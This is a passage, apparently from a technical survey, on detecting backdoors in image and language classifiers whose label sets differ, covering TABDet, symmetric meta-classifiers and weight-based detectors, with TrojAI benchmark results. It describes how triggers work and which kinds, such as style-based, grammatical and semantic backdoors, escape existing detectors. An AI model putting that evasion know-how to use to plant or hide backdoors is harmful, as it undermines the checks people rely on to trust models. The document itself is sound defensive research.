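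Replacing CIFAR-10 with the hand-picked TinyImageNet classes hurt detection more, lowering the AUC from 0.92 to 0.83 for pasted triggers but only from 0.95 to 0.94 for blended ones. TinyImageNet has no aeroplanes or horses, so rockets and camels stood in for them, and the detector evidently still works with such loose matches. However, both experiments used only ten classes.

### When there are no data for the new classes

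Without labelled examples, the defender cannot train even the clean shadow models. The TinyImageNet result suggests looking for a public dataset with a rough equivalent for each class. To do this, the defender must know what the classes mean, but a network behind a web service may return only numbered outputs. Camels can stand in for horses, but other classes, such as a factory's own categories of welding defect, may have no public equivalent.

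A defender could also try to recover training images from the suspect model, a step known as model inversion. Xu and colleagues describe a detector called DeepInspect that does this and therefore needs no clean data. Training shadow models on such images would be risky, though, because if the suspect model has a backdoor, the images might contain traces of the trigger, and the supposedly clean shadow models could learn it. A defender who has neither real data nor a good substitute is better off with a detector that needs no shadow models for the new task.

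### Getting by with fewer examples

More recent work has tried to use fewer example networks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unseen*, used 20 shadow models for a detector that first adapts every network to a common task, but they still trained the shadow models on data from the suspect model's own task. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) tests detection of backdoors that respond to a kind of content instead of an added pattern, using pools of 28 example networks drawn 500 times from a larger pool of 180. The comparison includes Universal Litmus Patterns only with the large pool, because its meta-classifier needs many examples.

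The TrojAI programme deliberately reduced the number of training networks it supplied, from about 1,000 in early image rounds to one clean and one backdoored network in some later rounds. The aim was to encourage general detectors that could adjust to a new kind of network from a single example. Reese and colleagues report that most teams adapted their methods to the smaller supply. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes, a detector that takes a network's weights as input exceeded an AUC of 0.95 with 20 training networks. However, these networks were small, and the detector was trained for that one label set.

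Training on more networks still helps where the defender can afford them. The accuracy of TopoTrigger, a detector that reconstructs possible triggers and then classifies them, rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in training networks. At that rate, going from 20 networks to 200 improves accuracy as much as going from 200 to 2,000, at a tenth of the cost.

One of the most successful TrojAI methods for scarce examples trains several "student" networks to imitate the suspect model, then tests for statistical differences between the students and that model. These differences are larger when the suspect model has a backdoor. The defender has to train new students for every suspect model, so the amount of training depends on the number of models inspected rather than the number of label sets.

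## Summarising outputs of any size in a fixed number of values

A defender can avoid some of this retraining by reducing every network's outputs to the same number of values, so that one meta-classifier accepts them all. The simplest ways to do this take a line or two of code, but they either still depend on class order or discard evidence. The main published method is TABDet, a detector by Lyu and colleagues that summarises how the outputs are distributed instead of passing them on individually.

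### Padding, sorting and keeping one score

Suppose a defender runs a photograph with a sticker through two backdoored networks, one with 5 classes and one with 50. The 5-class network gives its classes the probabilities 0.05, 0.70, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.03, and the third class is correct. The 50-class network gives 0.40 to the class it predicts, 0.10 and 0.08 to the next two most likely, and 0.01 to the correct class. The other 46 classes share the remaining 0.41.

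| Repair | 5-class network | 50-class network |
|---|---|---|
| Pad to 50 values | its 5 probabilities, then 45 zeros | all 50 probabilities |
| Keep the top three, sorted | 0.70, 0.12, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.08 |
| Keep the correct class only | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Padding with zeros discards no information, but the result still depends on class order, and a detector trained only on short label sets never learns to use the extra slots. The zeros can also mislead. They correctly give missing classes a probability of zero when the outputs are probabilities, but a log-probability of zero means a probability of one. Padding a 5-class network's log-probabilities to 50 slots therefore assigns a probability of one to each of the 45 classes that the network doesn't have.

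The three highest probabilities, sorted by size, can be taken from any network with at least three classes and don't depend on class order. They leave out 8% of the probability in the 5-class network and 42% in the 50-class one. They also omit which class came top, which can be the best evidence available. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a group of detectors that look for outputs leaning towards one class. It is suspicious if a network assigns three unrelated queries to class 4 with probability 0.9 each time, but not if it assigns them to classes 1, 3 and 5 with the same probability, and the sorted values can be identical in both cases. A meta-classifier built to treat classes symmetrically can track each class across queries without relying on how the classes are numbered.

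Keeping only the correct class's probability gives one value per query, and class order again makes no difference. However, the defender needs labelled queries, which rules out MNTD's tuned noise images, and can no longer see how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. The scale also still depends on the number of classes. For example, a score of 0.10 with 5 classes and a score of 0.01 with 50 classes are each half of what the correct class would get if the network guessed evenly.

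### Earlier uses of sorting and histograms

Sorting has worked across label sets in membership inference, where an attacker tries to find out whether a particular example was in a network's training data. The attack classifier in *ML-Leaks* (2018) uses only the network's three highest probabilities for that example, in descending order, or two if the network has only two classes. The attacker can therefore train it on the outputs of a shadow model trained on another dataset. With a shadow model trained on face photographs, the attack on a CIFAR-100 network had a precision and recall of 0.95, the same as with a shadow model trained on CIFAR-100.

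Transfer failed for other pairs, including MNIST and a set of shopping records called Purchase-10. Both have ten classes, so a difference in the number of classes did not cause the failure. The successful transfers also may not carry over to backdoor detection. Networks tend to be overconfident on examples they were trained on, and sorted probabilities preserve this overconfidence. With a backdoor, the class that receives the confidence may matter more, and sorting removes that information.

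*PerD* (García Soto, Chen and Koushanfar, 2022) summarises changes in the correct-class score as a histogram. It inserts an extra token into clean texts, measures how far the probability of the correct label falls each time, and counts the changes in each bin. The number of bins does not depend on how many texts or words the defender uses. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, then uses the histogram to label the network as clean or backdoored.

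García Soto and colleagues trained 80 sentiment networks themselves and got an AUC of 0.96 on the 20 they held out. But for the networks from NIST's *nlp-summary-jan2022*, they trained a separate meta-classifier for each architecture, because the architectures responded differently to the inserted token. Each sentiment meta-classifier had 16 networks for training and 4 for validation, far too few to measure its accuracy. Although the histograms all had the same length, the researchers evidently did not expect the values in them to be comparable between architectures.

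### What TABDet records

TABDet also inserts text into clean inputs, but it tries 62,599 phrases from a collection of five-word phrases in Google Books. With 16 inputs per phrase, the defender has to run about a million inputs through each suspect model. This takes much more computation than MNTD's ten queries and could be expensive if a web service charges for each query. But the phrases need no tuning, and the defender needs only the network's outputs.

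TABDet converts the outputs to log-probabilities and keeps some of them, depending on the task:

- For sentence classification, it keeps the values for the correct and the incorrect label on each input, or 32 numbers per candidate.
- For question answering, it keeps six values per input, or 96 in all. These include the values for the correct start and end of the answer, and for the first token as start and end. Networks of this kind conventionally point to the first token when a question has no answer.
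- For named-entity recognition, it keeps the value of the correct tag for each word that belongs to a name. The chosen sentences give 228 such values.

These lengths depend on the task, but they don't show how TABDet handles different numbers of classes. All its sentence classifiers have two labels, positive and negative. For named entities, it records only the correct tag, so adding tags would not lengthen the list.

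Anyone applying TABDet to a 50-class text classifier would have to decide which of the 49 wrong labels to record. Recording all 50 labels would give 800 values per candidate, 98% of them for wrong labels, compared with half in the two-class case. Recording only the correct label and the most probable wrong one would give 32 values for any number of classes. This seems more sensible, though Lyu and colleagues did not test it.

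### Pooling twice to reach one size

For each network, the recorded values form a table with M rows, one per feature, and N columns, one per candidate trigger. N is always 62,599, but M is 32, 96 or 228. TABDet shrinks the table in two steps.

It starts with the candidates, computing n/2 quantiles and an n/2-bin histogram from the N values in each row. The defender chooses n. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the data lies, so the 0.5 quantile is the median. The table now has M rows and n columns.

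TABDet then pools the features. It takes the M values in each column and replaces them with m quantiles, where m is another setting. The result has m rows and n columns for every task. With m = 10 and n = 24, for example, the sizes are:

| Task | Recorded values | After pooling candidates | After pooling features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 32 × 62,599 | 32 × 24 | 10 × 24 |
| Question answering | 96 × 62,599 | 96 × 24 | 10 × 24 |
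| Named-entity recognition | 228 × 62,599 | 228 × 24 | 10 × 24 |

The second step makes the sizes equal because it computes ten quantiles whether there are 32 numbers or 228. It also removes any dependence on the order of the rows, since quantiles don't change when the data are rearranged.

TABDet has to pool in this order, as a small example shows. Suppose a backdoored sentiment network classifies one sentence with four different candidates inserted, and the fourth resembles the trigger:

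| Label | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −5.90 |
| Incorrect | −4.60 | −3.90 | −4.60 | −0.003 |

A clean network gives the same values, except that candidate 4 has no special effect and gets −0.01 and −4.60. The lowest values in the two rows are −5.90 and −4.60 for the backdoored network, but −0.02 and −4.60 for the clean one, so the networks differ clearly. If TABDet pooled the two labels first, candidate 4 would give one value near zero and one very low value in both networks, and the reversed prediction would be very hard to detect.

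### Where the quantiles lie

Evenly spaced quantiles would spend most of the summary on ordinary candidates, which have little effect on either kind of network. TABDet therefore places most of its quantiles near the ends of the distribution. For 2h quantiles, the formula starts from

a_i = (1 + 10/(h − 1))^(−i), for i = 0, 1, …, h − 1

The lower half of the quantile levels are the values a_i/2, and the upper half are 1 − a_i/2. The levels start at the median and move outwards, and each step divides the remaining distance to 0 or 1 by the same factor. The published code sets the last a_i to zero so that the summary includes the minimum and the maximum.

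With 12 quantiles, h is 6 and the factor is 3. The lower levels are 0, 0.006, 0.019, 0.056, 0.167 and 0.5, and the upper levels are 1 minus each of these. Four of the six lower levels fall within the lowest 6% of values.

The histogram divides each row's range into equal bins and counts the values in each bin. Because every row has its own range, a row running from −10 to 0 can have the same counts as one running from −1 to 0. The histogram therefore describes the shape of the distribution, and only the quantiles show how low the log-probabilities go.

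Neither summary corrects for the way log-probabilities shift with the number of classes, so that shift passes straight into the quantiles.

### How well TABDet works

The meta-classifier is a small, fully connected neural network. Lyu and colleagues trained it on networks from NIST's collection: 60 sentence classifiers (24 with backdoors), 96 question-answering networks (60 with backdoors) and 54 named-entity networks (18 with backdoors). The training set mixed three architectures, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA.

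The TABDet paper compares its detector with three existing text detectors on the test networks. PICCOLO, which reconstructs likely trigger words, had an AUC of 0.87 for sentence classification and 0.72 for named entity recognition. AttenTD, which looks for abnormal patterns of attention inside the network, had an AUC of 0.60 for sentence classification. T-Miner, which uses a text generator to look for triggers, scored 0.50, though on only 19 networks. None of the three could handle question answering.

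TABDet did better than all of these detectors even when trained on one task at a time, so its advantage doesn't depend on joint training. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of 0.77 on the same NIST collection for a detector that used histograms of the weights.

Lyu and colleagues excluded one difficult attack from the named-entity result. Its trigger stands directly before a name and changes only that name's tag, so inserting candidate triggers at fixed places rarely activates it.

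They also replaced parts of the pooling method, keeping the size of the summary the same when they swapped the quantiles for maxima, minima or averages:

| Pooling | Sentence classification | Question answering | Named entities | All networks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Histogram only | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
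| Quantiles and histogram | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Averages work poorly because only a few candidates matter. If six of the 62,599 candidates lower a log-probability from −0.1 to −6, the average over all candidates falls by less than 0.001.

The AUC in the last column, which covers all networks together, can be above 0.5 even if a detector only recognises the task. In the test set, 56% of question-answering networks have backdoors, compared with 46% of sentence classifiers and 35% of named-entity networks. A detector that ranked the networks by task in that order would have an AUC of 0.59 without detecting any backdoors. Maximum, minimum and average pooling all score close to that. For a detector trained on several tasks, the AUC within each task is safer to rely on, and TABDet has high AUCs within each task.

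The choice of candidates also affects detection. With 24,267 two-word phrases instead of the five-word ones, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 for sentence classification, from 0.93 to 0.88 for question answering and from 0.86 to 0.73 for named entities. There were fewer two-word phrases than five-word ones, so it is unclear whether the phrases' length or their number caused the drop.

### No test on a task left out of training

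Lyu and colleagues tested TABDet only on tasks from its training set, so their results support training one detector on several tasks together but do not show whether it transfers to a new task. They could have tested transfer with the networks they already had, by training TABDet on the 156 sentence-classification and question-answering networks and testing it on the named-entity ones. TABDet also reached an AUC of 0.95 on two attacks that alter the network's word vectors, with about ten clean and ten backdoored networks for each comparison, but those networks classified sentiment as positive or negative, which was also a training task.

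Half of the recorded values for sentence classification belong to the incorrect label, so they are very low even in a clean network. All the named-entity values belong to correct tags, and most of them should be close to zero in a clean network. After the second pooling step, the same position in the summary can therefore have a different normal value for each task. A jointly trained meta-classifier can learn the normal values for each of the three tasks but cannot learn them for a fourth, so it is likely to have trouble on a new task.

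*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, the dissertation of TABDet's first author, repeats the same experiments and limitations in its chapter on TABDet and does not fill this gap. For future work, it suggests training a classifier on attention patterns and internal features together with the outputs. This might catch more backdoors, but the detector would again depend on the model's architecture, which TABDet was designed to avoid.

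### Backdoors that inserted phrases do not activate

TABDet can work only if some candidates activate the backdoor and this changes the network's outputs. A successful attack changes the outputs almost by definition. When Lyu and colleagues inserted the real triggers, the log-probabilities of the correct answers were clearly lower in the backdoored networks for all three tasks. It is much less certain that a fixed list of phrases will activate the backdoor, because that depends on what the attacker chose.

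When a trigger is made of inserted words, a phrase can activate the backdoor without matching it exactly. Backdoored sentiment networks correctly classified 97% of clean sentences, 2% of those with the full trigger, and 20% of those with only two words from a longer trigger. In question answering, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 89% to 20% with the full trigger and to 24% with part of it.

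Even so, the candidates have only a small effect on the values. Lyu and colleagues plotted only the lowest 0.01% of values, about 100 out of a million for sentence classification, to make the difference between clean and backdoored networks visible.

In some text attacks, the attacker rewrites sentences instead of inserting anything into them. The attacker can put them in the style of the Bible, or give them all an unusual grammatical structure, and train the network to respond to that. Adding a five-word phrase to an ordinary review is unlikely to produce either, and Lyu and colleagues say that TABDet cannot deal with such style-based attacks.

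The dissertation tested T-Miner and AttenTD on style and grammar triggers, with 12 networks per attack, and their accuracy was between 42% and 67%. Both detectors also scored only 50% on simple inserted words, so these results don't show that rewritten text is harder to detect. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence that it is. The paper tested three other detectors and found word triggers easier to detect than whole-sentence and grammatical ones, although the results varied a lot between datasets.

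Semantic backdoors in image networks are an even harder case. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* defines them as backdoors in which the attacker adds a new kind of image to the training set and labels all of it as the target class. For example, a traffic-sign network might learn to classify photographs of dogs as stop signs. The attacker has good reason to choose images unlike those of the original task, because overlap would reduce the network's normal accuracy. A defender could paste thousands of stickers onto photographs of signs without activating the backdoor, because the outputs would reveal it only if the queries included something like a dog.

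Clean networks can also produce suspicious outputs. Inserting "was a complete waste of" into a positive review should lower the probability of "positive", whether or not the network has a backdoor. Lyu and colleagues think TABDet's AUC is lower on named entities for a similar reason, since added words can change what a name refers to.

*EX-RAY* (2021) describes the same problem in image networks with 5 to 25 classes. When two classes look alike, slightly altering an image can move it from one to the other, so a clean network can be as sensitive to small changes as a backdoored one. When the detector ABS allowed for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it could wrongly flag more than 400 of 552 clean networks. A longer label set probably contains more pairs of similar classes, so a detector trained on networks with few classes may raise more false alarms on networks with many, even if its summary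 has a fixed size.

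## Building a detector that treats classes as interchangeable

TABDet shrinks every network's outputs to one size before passing them to the meta-classifier. A defender can instead keep the outputs at full length and build a meta-classifier that applies the same weights to every class, so that it runs on any number of classes, in any order.

### The same function for every class

The defender first groups the outputs by class instead of by query. With ten queries, MNTD's feature vector for a 43-class network has ten blocks of 43 scores. The same 430 numbers also make 43 short vectors, each holding one class's scores on the ten queries. Call the vector for class i x_i. *Deep Sets* (2017) gives a general design for networks that take an unordered collection of this kind:

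score = ρ(φ(x_1) + φ(x_2) + … + φ(x_K))

φ and ρ are ordinary small neural networks. φ turns one class's ten scores into a few features, the sum adds these features over all the classes, and ρ turns the total into a verdict. φ always takes ten numbers and ρ always takes the same number of features, so the sizes of their weight matrices don't depend on K. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the classes. According to *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), this design can still approximate any function that doesn't depend on the order of its inputs.

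For a small example, suppose there are two queries, and a class gets probability a on one and b on the other. Let φ(a, b) = max(0, a + b − 1), which is well above zero only if the network strongly favours that class both times. Here are two backdoored networks, one with three classes and one with five:

| Class | 3 classes: a, b | φ | 5 classes: a, b | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05, 0.04 | 0 | 0.05, 0.04 | 0 |
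| 2 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.02, 0.03 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.06 | 0 | 0.03, 0.03 | 0 |
| 4 | | | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 5 | | | 0.05, 0.10 | 0 |
| Sum | | 0.80 | | 0.65 |

If ρ flags any sum above 0.5, it flags both networks, and φ uses the same weights for both. Renumbering the classes moves the 0.80 to another row but doesn't change the sum. If the three-class network had instead favoured class 1 on one query and class 3 on the other, φ would be 0 for every class.

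### Invariance and equivariance

The detector's output should be invariant to renumbering the classes, but its inner layers only need to be equivariant, meaning that renumbering their inputs renumbers their outputs in the same way. If P is the renumbering, an invariant function satisfies f(Px) = f(x) and an equivariant one satisfies f(Px) = P f(x). In the table, the column of φ values is equivariant and the sum is invariant. An equivariant step followed by an invariant one is invariant overall, as *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains, so a designer can stack many equivariant layers and pool once at the end.

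The extra layers are useful because φ looks at each class alone, whereas a target class may stand out only in comparison with the others. *Deep Sets* shows that a linear layer with one number per class is equivariant only if it has the form

y_i = λx_i + γ(x_1 + … + x_K)

This layer has two weights for any K, while an ordinary layer from K numbers to K numbers has K².

However, a layer that accepts any number of classes may still behave differently when that number changes. With λ = 1 and γ = −0.5, the scores 1, 1 and 4 become −2, −2 and 1, so only the unusual class is positive. The scores 1, 1, 1, 4 and 1 become −3, −3, −3, 0 and −3, so no class is positive, because the layer adds γ times the sum of the scores and the sum grew with the number of classes. Subtracting the mean instead avoids this, giving −1, −1 and 2 for three classes and −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, 2.4 and −0.6 for five.

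### One accuracy curve per class

Sikka and colleagues at SRI International used this design in their 2020 detector, which requires white-box access and a few clean, labelled inputs. For each class, they measure how much each neuron in the second-to-last layer contributes to that class's score on images that the network assigns to other classes. They then force the highest-ranked neurons to fire strongly, a few at a time, and record how the network's accuracy falls. If the class is a backdoor's target, forcing a few neurons to fire strongly should be enough to make accuracy collapse.

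This gives one accuracy curve per class. A small network turns each curve into features. The detector combines these features by taking their maximum over the classes, and a linear layer then predicts whether the network has a backdoor. The researchers decided against computing features only from the curve with the steepest fall because they judged that this would not generalise to networks with different numbers of classes.

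The detector had an AUC of 0.89 on NIST's five-class traffic-sign networks and 0.75 on the collection with 5 to 25 classes. The second collection's longer label sets, greater number of architectures (23 instead of 3), new type of trigger, and inclusion of backdoors that affect only one or two source classes could all have contributed to the drop. On subsets of that collection, a version of the detector scored 0.95 when the trigger worked on every class, 0.63 when it worked on two, and 0.55 when it worked on one. Sikka and colleagues split each collection at random into training and test networks, so these are joint-training results.

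The curves also depend on the number of classes. If the forced neurons push every image into one class, accuracy falls to about 20% with 5 equally common classes but to 4% with 25.

### Tables of class against class

Some evidence concerns pairs of classes, such as a confusion table, which has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Each cell gives the share of the row's inputs that the network assigned to the column's class. When the defender renumbers the classes, they must reorder the rows and columns in the same way so that the diagonal still holds the correct classifications.

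The all-to-all attack shows why this matters. Suppose one network classifies every triggered sign correctly, while another has a perfect backdoor that moves each class on by one:

| True class | Clean: stop, speed limit, warning | Backdoored: stop, speed limit, warning |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Speed limit | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Warning | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

Reordering only the columns turns the clean network's table into the backdoored network's. A detector whose score stays the same when rows and columns are reordered independently must therefore give both networks the same score, even though the backdoored one misclassifies every triggered image.

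Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant and Equivariant Graph Networks*, worked out which linear layers respect joint renumbering of a table's rows and columns. Only two independent linear functions turn the table into a single invariant number: the sum of the diagonal and the sum of everything else. In a confusion table, these are the totals of correct and incorrect classifications. There are 15 independent equivariant linear layers from one table to another, whatever the table's size, whereas an unrestricted linear layer would need 625 weights for 5 classes and 390,625 for 25.

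The layer in *Deep Models of Interactions Across Sets* (2018) has only four weights and allows rows and columns to be reordered independently. Maron and colleagues compared it with their own layer in otherwise identical networks, and the four-weight version could not learn to sum the diagonal. The diagonal of a confusion table holds the correct predictions, so a detector built from four-weight layers could not measure accuracy.

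### SRI's layers and confusion-table detector

SRI's team in the TrojAI programme developed layers for several such symmetries. They wrote a general function as a polynomial and worked out which coefficients must be equal if renumbering is to make no difference. For three inputs, a polynomial with terms up to second order has 13 coefficients, but invariance leaves only four free:

y = a + b Σx_i + (c_0 − c_1) Σx_i² + c_1 (Σx_i)²

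For N inputs, the unrestricted count rises to N² + N + 1, but four are still enough for the invariant version.

In practice, each of SRI's layers applies a small linear layer to every cell, combines cells through a fixed set of pooling operations and applies another linear layer. For a class-by-class table, the set has six operations:

| Operation | What it gives for true class b1 and output b2 |
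|---|---|
| Copy | how often the network takes b1 for b2 |
| Diagonal | how often it classifies each class correctly |
| Transpose | how often it takes b2 for b1 |
| Column mean | how often it outputs b2, averaged over the true classes |
| Cell-by-cell product | two features of the same pair, multiplied |
| Matrix product | links from b1 to b2 through every third class |

The column mean helps detect an attack with a single target class, because the entries in that class's column rise. In an all-to-all attack, every column mean stays at its normal level, but the diagonal entries fall. Stacking layers produces the remaining linear operations, such as the row mean. SRI's team chose the six operations by removing those that other operations can replace. The team did not have a complete procedure for finding all the redundant ones, and wrote that training still needed to be more stable.

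They used these layers on NIST's February 2023 object-detection round, in which the suspect models locate and label objects in images. For each triggered input, the detector takes a table of how often the network classifies objects of class b1 as class b2. The detector treats both the classes and the inputs as interchangeable, so the defender can also vary the number of inputs. The detector had an AUC of 0.76.

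SRI's gradient-based detector, which summarises how the network's weights would change in response to triggered inputs, had an AUC of only 0.51 on the same round, down from 0.90 on an earlier image-classification round. SRI's team suggested that the inputs might not have activated the backdoors, or that the variety of triggers might have made the gradients inconsistent. If both detectors used the same inputs, the second explanation seems more likely, because those inputs did produce some evidence in the confusion tables. Another team's detector reached 0.93 on this round, so 0.76 is well short of what was possible.

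SRI also used symmetric networks on histograms of weights, but there the interchangeable items were the network's layers and not its classes.

### Networks that process other networks

Recent research on metanetworks, which take another network's weights as input, makes extensive use of symmetry, but usually only among hidden neurons. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) and *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) both attach learned vectors that mark each neuron's position, to stop the metanetwork from treating output neurons as interchangeable. This is sensible for general use, because swapping two outputs changes the function a network computes, whereas reordering hidden neurons together with their connections does not.

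In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) applied a metanetwork of this kind to backdoor detection. They trained 200 backdoored networks for each of three attacks, all on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture. Their best metanetwork had an AUC of at least 0.999 on each attack. A simpler metanetwork with the same symmetries scored 0.98 on one attack but only 0.45 and 0.55 on the other two, so having these symmetries is not enough for good detection.

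Because each output neuron has its own position marker, a detector trained only on CIFAR-10 networks has no trained marker for an eleventh class. A defender could give all the output neurons the same marker, since the presence of a backdoor doesn't depend on how the classes are numbered. In the last layer's weight matrix, one dimension corresponds to classes and the other to hidden neurons, so the two can be reordered independently. The four-weight layer that fails on confusion tables is therefore appropriate here. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues have already adapted it into a layer that updates each weight using the means of its row, its column and the whole matrix.

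### Pooling over a longer label set

The values inside a symmetric detector can still shift with the number of classes. Suppose φ gives 0.05 for every normal class and 0.80 for a backdoor's target class:

| Pooling | 5 classes, clean | 5 classes, backdoored | 100 classes, clean | 100 classes, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.25 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.75 |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
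| Maximum | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

With a sum, the clean 100-class network looks far more suspicious than the backdoored 5-class one. The mean is the same for all clean networks, but in a backdoored network with 100 classes, the target class barely changes it. The maximum looks ideal only because all the normal classes here have the same value. In real networks these values vary, so the maximum tends to rise with the number of classes and cause more false alarms.

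The best choice also depends on the attack. If an all-to-all backdoor raises every class to 0.80, the mean is 0.80 for any number of classes, but a layer that compares each class with the average detects no difference. Giving ρ several kinds of pooling at once therefore seems sensible. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues combine the mean, maximum and standard deviation when pooling neurons. The defender can also give ρ the number of classes, but if all the shadow models have between 5 and 25 classes, ρ will have to extrapolate to a model with 100.

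Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, studied a similar problem with the width of hidden layers. They point out that many metanetworks accept networks of any width, but nothing in the design of these metanetworks controls their predictions at widths missing from training. Rescaling the weights and replacing sums with means improved predictions on wider networks in every task they tried. When the networks' training settings also scaled with width in a particular way, performance held up at 42 times the training width.

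That success may not carry over to networks with different label sets. Ma and colleagues rely on the fact that a narrow and a wide network can compute the same function, for example when the wide one contains duplicate neurons, so the metanetwork should produce the same output for both. A 100-class network and a 5-class network perform different tasks, and there is no obvious pair of equivalent networks to match.

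Treating classes as interchangeable also discards their meanings. If a network misclassifies class 7 as class 8 on 30% of triggered inputs, a symmetric detector cannot use the fact that both are speed-limit signs with similar numbers. The defender could add a second table for the same images without the trigger, so that the detector can compare the two and discount mistakes the network makes without the trigger.

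Class-by-class tables require more memory, computation and data as the number of classes grows. A table has 625 cells for 25 classes and a million for 1,000, and the computation for a matrix product grows with the cube of the number of classes. With ten images per class, each row of a 1,000-class table has only ten classifications spread over 1,000 cells, so at least 99% of the cells are zero. When SRI's team applied symmetric layers to ten 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrices, the intermediate results did not fit in 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. Confusion tables for ten triggered inputs and 1,000 classes would have as many cells as those matrices.

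## Reading the weights instead of the outputs

A defender with white-box access can train a meta-classifier on the networks' weights without querying the networks. For a given architecture, nearly all the weights have the same arrangement whatever the label set, so a detector can avoid the size problem by ignoring the few that don't. But the values of the remaining weights still depend on the task, and nobody seems to have tested such a detector on a label set absent from its training.

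### Only the last layer changes shape

An image classifier turns each image into a fixed number of features, and its last layer computes one logit per class from them. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 features, so its last layer has 512 weights and one bias for each class. The rest of the network has about 11.2 million weights, regardless of the label set.

| Classes | Weights in the last layer | Share of the network |
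|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,130 | 0.05% |
| 43 | 22,059 | 0.20% |
| 100 | 51,300 | 0.46% |

Language networks built on the same language model, such as a sentiment network and a named-entity network, also differ in shape only at the output end. The first layer of a network can differ too if the inputs do, for example if one network takes greyscale images and another takes colour.

### A linear classifier for weights

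Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, treat every weight of a network as a feature and fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. If T is the list of a network's weights, the estimated probability of a backdoor is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · T + b)))

where training sets the coefficients w and the constant b. Each architecture needs its own classifier. Several steps come before the regression:

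1. **Match the tensors.** A tensor is a block of weights, such as one layer's weight matrix. If a few tensors differ in size between networks, Huster and colleagues drop them and treat the networks as having the same architecture. Their example is the last layer of networks with different classes.
2. **Subtract a reference model.** In most TrojAI rounds, all networks of one architecture start from the same pretrained network. Subtracting its weights leaves only the changes that fine-tuning made.
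3. **Normalise.** The defender divides each tensor by its standard deviation.
4. **Sort, if the networks have no common starting point.** The defender arranges the values within each tensor from lowest to highest.
5. **Select tensors.** The defender fits a trial classifier to each tensor and keeps the 25 that do best on held-out networks. Otherwise, a table of word vectors with 20 million weights could crowd out a more informative layer with 64.
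6. **Select weights.** The defender measures how well each weight separates the training networks by itself, and keeps the 1,000 whose AUCs are furthest from 0.5.

Subtracting the pretrained weights helps because of the normalisation that follows. Subtraction alone moves every network's features by the same amount, so it cannot make the two groups easier to separate with a linear rule. Suppose fine-tuning changes three weights by 0.01, −0.02 and 0.01 in one network, and by twice as much in another. After subtraction and normalisation, both networks have the values 0.71, −1.41 and 0.71. Without subtraction, the pretrained weights would dominate the standard deviation and the two networks would still have different values. Leaving out the reference model lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 on one object-detection round and from 0.97 to 0.90 on a question-answering round.

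It is not obvious what the classifier detects. Huster and colleagues found that the average size of the weights did no better than guessing at identifying backdoored ResNet networks from TrojAI's September 2022 image round. They checked this because a backdoored network has to react strongly to a small trigger, so it might have larger weights. A random forest that received the size of each tensor separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights contain some evidence of the backdoor that their average size does not show.

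### Results on the TrojAI rounds

The table compares the linear classifier with two other weight-based detectors that Reese and colleagues describe. A team from ICSI, a research institute, reduced the weights to statistics such as the mean, the median and the singular values (which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions). SRI's detector used histograms.

| Round | Task | Linear classifier | ICSI statistics | SRI histograms |
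|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Three language tasks | 0.77 | – | 0.77 |
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.88 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | – | 0.68 |
| 12 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | – |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.95 | – |

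Each team retrained its detector for every round, so these AUCs support only the weakest claim of generality, that the method works when retrained. By that standard, the linear classifier is impressive. Huster and colleagues used the same procedure in every round and matched or beat the best competing team on rounds 10, 11 and 14, even though their competitors usually tailored their methods to each round.

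SRI tried its confusion tables on Round 13, the object-detection round. The training and test networks in that round differed in distribution and triggers, and the linear classifier did no better than chance. The only method on the leaderboard to score above 0.8 reconstructed triggers. Huster and colleagues chose their classifier's one adjustable setting by cross-validation, which tests on held-out training networks, so it cannot detect a difference between training and test networks.

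ICSI's result of 0.75 suggests that the weights contained usable evidence in this round, but extracting it took 34 hours of computing, compared with less than an hour in each of the other rounds the team reported. A new label set also changes the distribution of the weights, so round 13 gives some reason to doubt that a weight-based detector can be reused across label sets. It isn't a direct test, because the triggers changed too.

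### Sorting the weights

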